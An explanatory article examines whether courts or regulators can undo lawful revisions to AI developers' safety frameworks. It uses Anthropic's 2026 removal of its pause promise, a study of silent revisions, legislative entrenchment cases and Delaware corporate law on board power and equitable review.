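# Can courts or regulators void lawful changes to AI developers' safety commitments?

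## What are AI safety commitments, and what would it mean to void a change to them?

AI safety commitments are public promises by developers of the most capable AI models about how they will keep those models from causing a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. The most detailed promises are in safety frameworks, documents that set out how a developer will assess and limit catastrophic risk from its models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their own within months, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that have published one.

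The companies write these documents and keep the right to rewrite them. Anthropic has published nine versions in three years. When a revision loosens a promise, people outside the company who valued the old wording may want a court or regulator to step in. That is hard to arrange if the change was lawful, meaning that the people entitled to propose and approve it did so, and followed the procedure required by the company's own rules and the law. Whether a court or regulator can do anything about a lawful change depends on what the promise was, who is complaining, and what they want done.

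### Inside a safety framework

A framework is essentially a set of if-then rules. A good example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company later replaced. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need more protection. One threshold in version 2.2 is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

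To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company runs tests of what the model can do, called evaluations. Anthropic promised to run a full set whenever a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. It defined this as either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements from further training and similar methods.

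The "then" is a set of safeguards, which Anthropic grouped into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The weapons threshold triggers ASL-3, which has a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by non-state attackers. If the safeguards were not ready, version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to use stopgap measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it could not, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, and it would stop training any model of equal or greater ability.

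The same document sets out how it can be changed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, propose a change. The board of directors approves it "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company. Under this clause, the Trust is consulted but cannot block a change. Anthropic also promised to publish the new text before it took effect and to record the differences in a change log. The clause does not exempt any part of the policy from change or set a waiting period.

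Anthropic also reserved the right, in a footnote to the amendment rule, to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

### The promise to pause, before and after February 2026

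On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause training. The introduction to version 2.2 described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 2.2 later applied this commitment to models still in training. If one turned out to be as capable as a model that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

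Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include the stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem, in which a party loses by doing alone what would be best if everyone did it. It argued that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If one pauses and the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded in the same passage that this situation "has not yet arisen". In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) added two practical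 difficulties. The science of testing models was too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and one company might be unable to build some of the higher safeguards alone, since a RAND report had judged the strictest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

What Anthropic gave up in February 2026 was mostly its promise about later and more dangerous models, for which the safeguards did not yet exist. The sentence about pausing concerned ASL-3 security, and Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped a pledge to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, more carefully states that Anthropic "no longer implies" it will pause. It adds that the footnote had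 made every commitment conditional in principle, and that Anthropic lowered none of the protections it already had. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes a similar case for the company in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), arguing that it could always revise the policy, though it had been easy to get the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast".

Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic let people believe the commitment was binding and did not correct them. They worry mainly that the change weakens the incentive to deploy models safely. Under the old commitment, deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention. They expect much less reaction if Anthropic publishes a report admitting high risk and deploys the model anyway. They also fear that other developers will treat the change as an excuse. In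 *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the company has replaced hard barriers to release with arguments that it finds reasonable itself. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* quotes Chris Painter, the director of METR, the nonprofit that introduced the idea of responsible scaling policies, on a possible "frog-boiling" effect.

Reactions were mixed. Painter liked the new emphasis on transparent reporting of risk, and Williams and Freund came to view the change favourably on balance, because they prefer candour about constraints to a promise the company would not keep. They list six concerns, but none is that Anthropic skipped a step in its procedure.

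Anthropic amended version 3.0 four times between April and July 2026, and its policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, lists version 3.4, effective 8 July, as current. Anthropic has not restored the unilateral promise, but in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) it commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that it leads the field with a highly capable model and that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own protections fall short of theirs. It adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. The amendment rule is almost unchanged, except that Anthropic now need only publish a change by the day it takes effect.

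In February Anthropic gave up a promise to pause that others could hold it to, but it has still paused some work since then. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI paused training around the start of September. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up. The company's chief executive presented its latest measures as voluntary steps that it hopes to formalise over time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", while arguing that the industry must slow down.

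### Is the example typical?

Zhu's September 2026 study is the best evidence on how developers revise these documents. Zhu collected every public version he or she could find of the twelve developers' frameworks, and any explanations the developers published for their revisions. Zhu then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, matching the commitments in the older text with those in the newer one. The comparison covered 710 commitments, including those that appear only in the newer text.

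A change counts as material in the study if it alters at least one of six features of a commitment: its scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, how much the developer must disclose, or what follows from a result. Replacing "must" with "may" is material, and so is deleting a named item from a list of things the developer will test. The coder decides whether a change is silent by asking whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Sometimes the account mentions the commitment, or its general class, but doesn't describe what happened to it. Zhu counts those cases as silent on the strict reading but not on the lenient one.

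Eight of the twelve pairs came with some kind of account. The other four all belong to xAI, which published none. In those eight pairs, Zhu found 392 material changes, of which 252 (64%) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. Excluding newly added commitments, 230 of the 306 material changes across all twelve pairs weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. On the strict reading, 70% of the weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

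The revision from version 2.2 to 3.0 is the largest in the set, with 86 material changes. Anthropic has published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for five of its revisions, but not for this one. Of the 86 changes, 58 were silent on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one. Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up unilateral commitments, but it did not mention, for example, that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also moved its commitments on security audits into its compliance framework, a separate document that a developer publishes to satisfy a statute, and did not say in the announcement where they had gone.

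These figures should be treated with some caution. A system built on Claude did the first round of coding. Zhu, the only human coder, then decided 244 of the 710 entries individually, spot-checked the rest, and later reviewed every entry on which repeat runs by the model disagreed. Claude is made by Anthropic, one of the companies studied, though Anthropic's results do not look flattering. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty, their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent was 0.59 and 0.60 on a standard scale where 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreement was between "announced" and "partly announced". On the simpler question of whether the account pointed to the change at all, they agreed with Zhu 94% of the time. The lenient figure is therefore safer to rely on, and three changes in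 ten with no mention at all is still a lot. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive and instead criticizes the rules, because California's duty to publish and justify a material modification and the European duty to supply a changelog both leave room for an account that never lists what changed.

### Breaking a promise and changing it first

If Anthropic had deployed a model in January 2026 that could dramatically speed up AI progress, without ASL-4 security, it would have violated version 2.2 of its policy, which required that security for such a model. The same deployment in March would not have violated the policy then in force, because after the February amendment the policy listed security of that grade only among its recommendations for the industry. A critic of the March deployment would have to challenge the amendment or argue that the company had misled people about how firm the old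 promise was.

Even the January case would not be a clear win in court. A voluntary policy is not automatically a legal obligation, so anyone suing over a breach must first identify a legal rule that makes the promise enforceable. But they can at least point to a difference between what the company said it would do and what it did. There is no such difference if the company changes the promise before acting.

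An episode from May 2025 comes close to this pattern. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May, and its one substantive change was to narrow the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Later that month, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It said in the change log that the weapons scenarios it feared involved many users gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's refusals) than through theft by an employee. These reasons may well be good. Still, Anthropic weakened the standard shortly before it had to meet it, and because it followed its own rules for making changes, nobody could accuse it of failing to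 meet the old standard. thezvi thinks it is better to drop a commitment openly than to break it silently later, and that silently rewriting it just before a release is worse than either. Anthropic disclosed its May 2025 change, but the timing is the kind that worries critics.

A developer can also break its own amendment rule, which makes the change unlawful. Someone might argue this about version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had promised to record "any differences from the prior draft" in its change log, but the entry for version 3.0 has only two sentences. One calls the update a comprehensive rewrite, and the other links to a summary. The argument looks weak, because board approval turns a draft into policy and the clause doesn't make a full change log a condition of adoption.

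### Five things "voiding" could mean

People who say a court should "void" a change may mean any of five results. The differences are easiest to see if we apply each result to version 3.0.

1. A court declares the change void. Version 3.0 then never had legal effect, for anybody, and anyone whom the point concerns can raise it at any time. A contract to commit a crime is void in this sense.

2. A court sets aside a change that was voidable. Here version 3.0 is effective until the court rules, and the court rules only if someone entitled to ask does so. A person tricked into signing a contract is in this position and may keep the contract or escape it. That person can also lose the choice by waiting too long or by accepting the contract after learning the truth.

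3. A court orders the company to go back to its old practice. Such an order is an injunction, a command to do something or to stop doing it, and a company that disobeys risks punishment for contempt of court. An injunction is aimed at conduct. A judge could forbid Anthropic to train a certain kind of model without certain security and leave the wording of its policy alone.

4. A court or regulator penalises the company and leaves the change in force. Anthropic would pay a fine, perhaps for the way it described the change, and version 3.0 would carry on as before.

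5. A regulator lets the change stand on conditions, such as advance notice of the next one, outside review, or keeping an old safeguard for a year. The usual instrument is a consent order, a settlement that binds the company and carries penalties if the company breaks it.

The first two sound the most drastic but might achieve the least. If a court struck out version 3.0 and revived version 2.2, it would also revive version 2.2's amendment clause, and the board could adopt the same changes again at its next meeting. Version 3.0 is also no longer the current text. The board is supposed to have approved each of the four later versions separately, and Anthropic would surely argue that this makes version 3.4 valid even if version 3.0 is void. Someone who wants a lasting return of the pause promise needs an injunction that also restrains future amendments, or a regulator with approval power, meaning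 legal power to accept or reject a change before it takes effect. A fine restores nothing, but a developer planning another change may care more about the risk of being fined for it than about a ruling on the last one.

Zhu's findings matter most for the second result, because a right to set a change aside can lapse if its holder does nothing, and a person who relies on the developer's announcement may not learn for months that a commitment has been removed. Courts often make allowances for a claimant who could not have known, but they are less forgiving if the full text was on a public website all along.

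### Who may ask

A court can void a change only if someone with standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, brings one. In US federal courts, a private claimant must show a concrete and personal injury, that the defendant's conduct caused it, and that the court's ruling would probably remedy it. State courts apply their own tests, some of which are looser.

The main difficulty in challenging a change to a safety commitment is showing an injury. A person who fears that a model trained without a pause will contribute to a disaster is claiming a future harm that everyone else faces too. Federal judges generally dismiss such claims as too speculative or as a matter for elected officials. A business that paid for a service because of a specific safety promise has a better case, since it can point to money spent.

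Federal courts also test standing separately for each remedy. The business that overpaid last year may recover its loss but be denied an injunction unless it shows a real threat of being harmed again. A statute can authorise an attorney general or an agency to sue without having been injured, but the official must stay within the statute's terms, which may provide only for a fine.

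## Can a developer make a safety commitment that it cannot later undo?

A developer that wants a promise to last can try to limit its own power to change it. Lawyers call this entrenchment, which means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary rule, or impossible to change. Under procedural entrenchment, the people in charge can still change the rule, but only with a supermajority, such as two-thirds of the votes, or with another body's consent. Absolute entrenchment removes the power to change the rule. Germany's constitution, for instance, forbids any amendment that would abandon its basic principles of human dignity and democracy, and courts in a few countries have struck down constitutional amendments.

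Most writing on entrenchment concerns parliaments, but company boards face a similar problem, since the people in power today may want to control what their successors do.

### Can a parliament bind the next one?

The traditional answer is no. In *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934), landowners facing a slum clearance relied on a 1919 Act under which any inconsistent rule on compensation had no effect. The English Court of Appeal applied a later, less generous Act anyway, because Parliament can always repeal what it has passed. The US Supreme Court stated the same rule in *Fletcher v Peck* (1810), but held that repealing a law could not cancel property rights people had acquired under it, so Georgia could not take back land it had already sold.

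An Australian case shows how a legislature can get around the rule. In 1929 the parliament of New South Wales passed a law requiring voters to approve, in a referendum, any bill to abolish its upper house, the Legislative Council. A bill to repeal this requirement also needed a referendum. A new government under Jack Lang then got two bills through both houses without a referendum, one to repeal the requirement and one to abolish the Council. Members of the Council sued before the bills could receive royal assent. In *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan*, the High Court of Australia upheld an injunction by three votes to two in 1931, and the Privy Council in London agreed the next year.

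The judges relied on a British statute of 1865 that let colonial legislatures alter their own powers, provided they did so in whatever "manner and form" the law then required. On this view, the parliament of 1929 had kept the power to abolish the Council but changed the procedure for using it. The state put abolition to a referendum in 1961, and voters rejected it.

The constitutional lawyer H. W. R. Wade pointed out in 1955 that New South Wales was subject to a higher law and the parliament at Westminster is not, so *Trethowan* may prove little about a sovereign legislature. But a company, like New South Wales, has only the powers that a statute gives it, and the statute can make an extra step binding.

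Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule went further in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002), arguing that American legislatures should be free to entrench ordinary statutes. They found no prohibition in the text of the US Constitution, and noted that legislatures already bind their successors by borrowing money, signing long contracts and building things that are expensive to remove. They saw formal entrenchment as another way of doing this, useful when people will act only if they trust a policy to last. They accepted that a legislature might misuse entrenchment, as it might any of its other powers.

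John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in 2003 that entrenchment would let a temporary majority put its policies beyond the reach of later elections. The comparison with debt is also imperfect, because a government that inherits a large debt can still choose how to spend its remaining money, while an entrenched statute takes away its choice about the policy. The Constitution already allows lasting rules to be made by amendment, which takes far wider agreement than a single vote in Congress.

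The objection seems right for legislatures but much less so for companies, because nobody has to buy shares in a developer whose rules constrain its directors, and a buyer can read the rules first. The worry that the entrenched rule will turn out to be wrong still applies to companies.

### Where the promise sits

Anthropic is a Delaware company. Under Delaware law, how hard a commitment is to change depends mainly on the document that contains it.

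| Where the commitment sits | Who can change it | How firmly it binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Management policy | The executives responsible for it | Hardly at all, unless the board steps in |
| Board resolution | A majority of the directors at a valid meeting | Until the next vote |
| Bylaw | The shareholders, and the directors too if the certificate allows it | Weakly if the directors share the power |
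| Contract | The company and the other party, by agreement | The company can break it, but may have to pay damages or obey an injunction |
| Certificate of incorporation | The board and then the shareholders, by majority vote, sometimes with a separate vote of an affected class of shares | Firmly, and more so with a supermajority clause |

The certificate of incorporation, often called the charter, is the founding document a company files with the state. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the board can amend, is near the top of the table, among the easiest promises to change.

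A supermajority clause in the certificate can require a larger vote of shareholders or directors than the statute does. The statute then requires the same larger vote to remove the clause. Otherwise, a simple majority could delete the clause and then do what it had forbidden. New South Wales used the same device when it made the referendum requirement cover its own repeal. Delaware judges read these clauses narrowly. In *Centaur Partners v National Intergroup* (1990), the state's Supreme Court insisted on clear and unambiguous wording before it would let a minority of shareholders block a majority.

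A company can sometimes get around even a clear clause. Laster (2026), in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, recalls two old decisions about preferred shareholders who were owed unpaid dividends. A company could not cancel the dividends by amending its certificate, but it could do so through a merger that converted the shares into something else. Delaware courts test each method by its own rules, even when two methods have the same result. A developer that entrenched a safety commitment against amendment would therefore have to protect it against mergers as well. It probably could not make the commitment permanent, because the statute gives every company a general power to amend its certificate.

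Delaware law also limits a board's power to bind its successors. In 1998 the directors of Quickturn Design Systems, who were fighting a hostile takeover, adopted a rule that stopped any newly elected board from removing a key takeover defence for six months. The Delaware Supreme Court struck the rule down in *Quickturn Design Systems v Shapiro*. Section 141(a) of the state's corporation statute puts the board in charge of the business unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise, and Quickturn's certificate did not. A board resolution never to weaken a safety framework has the same problem, because it would restrict later boards' control of the business.

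### Binding the board by contract

Companies have often tried to get the same result by contract. When the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, it agreed not to take eighteen kinds of action without the approval of its founder, Ken Moelis. These included adopting the annual budget, appointing senior officers and entering an expensive new line of business. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023.

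In 2024 Vice Chancellor Laster, of Delaware's Court of Chancery, held many of these terms void because they were not in the certificate and together restricted the directors' judgment too much. The company argued that the fund had waited too long, a defence known as laches, but this failed because delay cannot make a void term valid.

The ruling alarmed companies with similar agreements, and the legislature quickly reversed its effect for the future. According to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*, the new section 122(18) took effect on 1 August 2024 and allows such agreements with stockholders if the certificate could lawfully contain the same terms. The section did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the Moelis case continued.

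On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). It did not decide whether the terms violated section 141(a), but held that a violation would make them voidable rather than void, because the company could have put them in its certificate. The fund therefore had to sue within three years of the 2014 agreement, as Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* explains, and it was about six years late.

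Laster had to apply this ruling in June 2026, when he approved the settlement in *Dollens*. He reads it as a general rule that a Delaware company's act is voidable at most if the company could have reached the same result by some lawful means, and that the challenger has to explain why no such means would have worked. Laster welcomes the result because void acts had caused serious trouble for companies and their advisers, though he calls the main precedent for it "a weak foundation".

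The new law makes it easier to bind a board to a safety commitment, but it may also make it harder to undo a board's action that breaks an entrenched rule. Section 122(18) seems to allow a developer to sign a contract with a shareholder, perhaps a foundation that owns a single share, promising not to weaken its safety framework without that shareholder's consent. But suppose a bylaw required an outside body's consent to any change in the framework, and the directors changed it without asking. The change is probably voidable, because the directors could lawfully have made it with that consent. The outside body could therefore approve it afterwards, and anyone who wanted it set aside would have to sue promptly.

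If the requirement were in the certificate, the answer would be less certain. In a passage that Laster quotes, the Supreme Court still treats "acts specifically prohibited by the corporation's charter" as void. A clause that prohibits the change outright fits that description better than one that allows it with consent.

### What Anthropic has entrenched

Anthropic has used its certificate to entrench control over who sits on the board. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to offer shares to the public, describes two special shares, neither of which carries any right to profits.

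The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the single Class T share. Anthropic intends the Trust to be an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The share generally lets the trustees elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board, but it carries no other votes on general shareholder business. The trustees also choose their own successors. The Class F share will belong to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder business, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose.

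Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds some detail on how long these powers last. If most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, it follows the split among the Class A shares, which are the ones on sale to the public. It disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The Class T share has no expiry date. Employees will hold Class E shares, with votes on a few matters only, and business partners such as Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which generally have no votes. (OpenAI's Class N shares are quite different, since its nonprofit parent uses them to appoint directors.)

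The Trust's right to fill a majority of board seats does not guarantee that its directors are a majority of the board. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that on 7 October the Trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats but had left one empty. Its directors therefore held three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could break a tie.

The certificate in force before the offering required the Trust's consent, plus supermajorities of several classes of shares, to turn the Class T share into ordinary stock. loops found no clause in the certificate that let other shareholders overrule the Trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the separate trust agreement. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier version, reports that amending the certificate to modify the Trust also required the votes of at least 75% of the board.

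However, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's original account of the design, mentions failsafe provisions that let large enough supermajorities of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, reads the new filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If he is right, the Trust is well protected against outside investors but much less so against the people who run and staff the company.

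Outsiders also have little chance of enforcing the trust agreement, which Anthropic published with the filing. To sue, a shareholder or group of shareholders must have held at least 10% of a defined pool of votes for a year, and must keep that stake throughout the lawsuit (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). The trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share have separate rights to enforce the agreement. For a company of Anthropic's size, 10% is a very large investment, and few people who care mainly about safety could meet the requirement.

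### Does any of this protect the safety framework?

The Trust cannot directly block changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its entrenched power is to choose directors, who approve those changes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. In the certificate, loops found nothing closer to a safety rule than a duty to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This notice gives the Trust time to act through its directors, but no veto of its own.

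The certificate contains one promise about safety, the company's stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. That purpose is harder to change than the policy, but it is too general to determine whether a board must pause training. Experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026).

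The trustees do have some vetoes over safety decisions. Both the board and the Trust must approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. The Trust must also approve the outside experts who review such reports. But these vetoes are in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the board can change after merely consulting the Trust. Anthropic added the veto over reviewers by amendment in April 2026 and could remove it the same way.

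If the trustees disliked a change, their remedy would be to replace the directors who voted for it and hope the new ones would reverse it. The threat of replacement could be powerful, because directors who expect to lose their seats may drop a proposal before a vote. But the threat depends on the trustees' willingness to use their power, and it gives a court nothing to enforce.

### What would have stopped version 3.0?

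Suppose that in February 2026 Anthropic's certificate had required the Trust's consent to any weakening of the promise to pause, and had protected that requirement against repeal. If the board had then adopted version 3.0 after only consulting the Trust, the change would have been unlawful, and the trustees could have asked the Court of Chancery to set it aside. They would have had a much stronger claim to standing than a member of the public, because the board would have violated their right to withhold consent.

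If the trustees had consented, version 3.0 would have been as lawful as it is now. They might well have consented, since Anthropic's argument about competitors could have persuaded them too. Entrenchment makes a change unlawful unless the company takes the extra step. It does not give a court the power to void a lawful change. In *Trethowan*, the judges stopped Lang's bills because there had been no referendum, and they would not have objected on that ground if the voters had approved the bills. Absolute entrenchment also works by making changes to the rule unlawful, but no extra step can make them lawful.

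The promise to consult is not much of an obstacle either. If Anthropic's board had skipped the consultation in February, it would have broken its own policy, but a court would probably not have set aside its decision for that alone, since the directors could rewrite the policy themselves. A consent requirement in the policy would be nearly as weak, because the Delaware Supreme Court held in Quickturn that a board cannot limit a future board's core authority to manage the company.

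Someone would also have to define what counts as a weakening. A clause covering all 86 material changes that Zhu counted in version 3.0 would have required the Trust to approve a lot of minor redrafting. A clause covering only the promise to pause would have left Anthropic free to narrow the definitions and tests that determine when a pause is due.

### Is it worth binding a developer this firmly?

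The best argument for making a safety commitment binding is that other people need to rely on it. A rival developer that is willing to pause if Anthropic does, or an employee who joins Anthropic because of its safety policy, gets little from a commitment that the board can drop at its next meeting. Binding also protects against the developer's own temptation to back out. A developer is most likely to drop a promise to stop when stopping is expensive, and that may be when the public needs the promise most.

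However, Anthropic's change log contains several rules that it would have been unwise to freeze. The first version of the policy called for a full round of tests every three months. Anthropic extended this to six in October 2024, saying that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to run tests often instead of improving them. It has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026, in April and July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If each correction had needed a supermajority of shareholders, some might never have happened. But these are Anthropic's own explanations, and a company that wanted to escape an inconvenient promise would probably also call it a technical mistake, which is a reason to want somebody outside management to check the explanation.

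The choice is difficult because a judge can enforce only a fairly definite rule, and such rules go out of date quickly in this field. "Run these tests every three months" is easy to enforce but became a poor rule within about a year. Anthropic's current promise to delay development when it has "clear evidence" of a lead over its competitors should stay useful longer, but a court would struggle to decide whether the company had broken it.

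Putting guardians in charge of the rule avoids some of this, though guardians can be wrong too. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) describes them as "agents without principals, answerable to nobody but themselves". When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the ice cream brand's social mission. Ben & Jerry's risk, as Fortune summarizes it, is that such guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they set out to achieve. The paper discusses letting a supermajority of investors dismiss them. Investors could then remove guardians who had made serious mistakes, but they would be most tempted to use this power when the guardians were insisting on an expensive pause.

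A developer could instead entrench the procedure for changing its safety framework and leave the technical rules open to revision. Its certificate might require public notice, written reasons and the consent of an independent body before the developer loosened any safeguard, with an exception for emergencies. The settlement in *Dollens* is somewhat similar. Goosehead's founders had a contractual veto over many of the board's decisions. The settlement lets the board override that veto if the directors reasonably decide that their legal duties require them to. The directors must normally give the founders notice and a hearing first, and the founders can challenge the decision in court. With a similar clause in its certificate, Anthropic could still have adopted version 3.0, but it would have had to persuade the Trust first or be ready to defend its reasons in court.

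## Can a corporate court set aside a change that followed the company's rules?

In Delaware, a board can follow every rule and still lose in court. The state's Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes inside Delaware companies, is a court of equity, so its judges can stop people from using a legal power unfairly. Faegre Drinker's *An Entirely Fair Transaction Might Still Be Inequitable or Unjustified* (2021) quotes the state Supreme Court's statement in *Bäcker v. Palisades* that directors' actions are "twice tested", first for legal authorization and then for equity.

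In that case, a father and son who were both directors needed a third director present for a quorum. They tricked the third director into attending, according to the law firm Morris James, and then used their majority to reinstall the son as chief executive. The court held their actions invalid because of the deception, whether or not they had complied with the company's formal rules.

As far as anyone knows, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy passes the first test, so a shareholder who wanted to undo it would have to rely on the second.

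### The Chris-Craft meeting

In the autumn of 1971, some shareholders of Chris-Craft Industries who were unhappy with its results planned a proxy fight, a campaign to replace the board by collecting other shareholders' votes before the annual meeting. The company's bylaws set that meeting for 11 January 1972. The shareholders filed notice of their campaign with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 16 October. Two days later, the directors amended the bylaws to move the meeting up to 8 December, which left the challengers little time to clear their material with the Commission and win votes.

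In *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries, Inc.* (1971), the directors had moved the company's annual meeting from January 1972 to December 1971. They argued that they had strictly complied with a recent change to Delaware's corporation statute that gave them the power to do this. Two of the Delaware Supreme Court's three justices answered that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible". They concluded that the directors were trying to stay in office by obstructing a legitimate challenge, and told the lower court to cancel the December date and reinstate the January one.

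The challengers sued five days after hearing of the change, before the meeting, so the court could restore the old date. The chief justice, who dissented, still thought they had sued too late.

Critics of version 3.0 might want to cite this case, in which directors lawfully changed a rule shortly before it could hurt them and a court restored the old one.

### Why the later cases concern votes

Judges have mostly used *Schnell* to protect shareholders' votes, not as a general power to undo unfair corporate decisions. The leading modern case began when Marion Coster inherited half of UIP, a property services company in Washington, from her husband. She and the owner of the other half could not agree on directors, so she asked the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian with broad powers over the company. The board then sold a one-third stake to a long-serving executive for about $41,000.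 The sale cut Coster's share from a half to a third, broke the deadlock and ended her case for a custodian.

In *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc.* (2023), the Delaware Supreme Court let the sale stand and combined several overlapping tests into one. The new test applies when directors interfere with an election, or with a shareholder vote in a contest for control. The directors must first prove that they faced a real threat to an important corporate interest and that their motives were not selfish or disloyal. They must then prove that their response was reasonable given the threat, and that it did not deprive shareholders of a vote or coerce them into voting a particular way. UIP's board passed this test because a custodian's appointment could have let business partners end key contracts, and because Coster could still win votes by siding with either of the other two owners.

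The justices also approved of limiting *Schnell* to cases in which directors use their legal powers to interfere with shareholders' voting for selfish reasons. They cited an earlier remark that judges use the doctrine "only sparingly", typically when directors' ordinary duties offer no clear remedy. Nearly all the cases they collected involve matters such as meeting dates, nomination deadlines, or new shares issued to dilute a rival.

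*Hollinger International v. Black* (2004) comes closer to a change of policy. Conrad Black, who controlled the newspaper company, amended its bylaws so that the board could not block a deal he wanted. The statute allowed the amendments, but the court struck them down as inequitable. But the dispute was still about who controlled the company.

Judges guard elections so closely because shareholders who dislike how directors run a company can generally only sell their shares or vote the directors out, and directors who tamper with the vote take away the second option. *Coster* would probably help the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which votes as a shareholder, if Anthropic's board changed the rules to stop the Trust from electing directors. It would not help the Trust object to a change in the Responsible Scaling Policy, because weakening a safety framework doesn't affect any shareholder's vote.

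### The benefit of the doubt

A challenge to the policy itself would have to rest on directors' ordinary duties. Directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care, to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, to put the company's interests ahead of their own. Judges begin with the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless the challenger rebuts that presumption, the court will uphold any decision that has a rational business purpose, even if the judge would have decided differently.

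Morris James gives *Simeone v. Walt Disney* (2023) as an example of this deference. Disney had publicly opposed a Florida law restricting classroom teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity, and the state retaliated against the special district that governed Disney's land. A shareholder suspected that the directors had put their own beliefs ahead of the company's interests and asked to inspect company records. The judge refused the request because the directors had considered the question, including employees' views, and there was no sign of a personal conflict.

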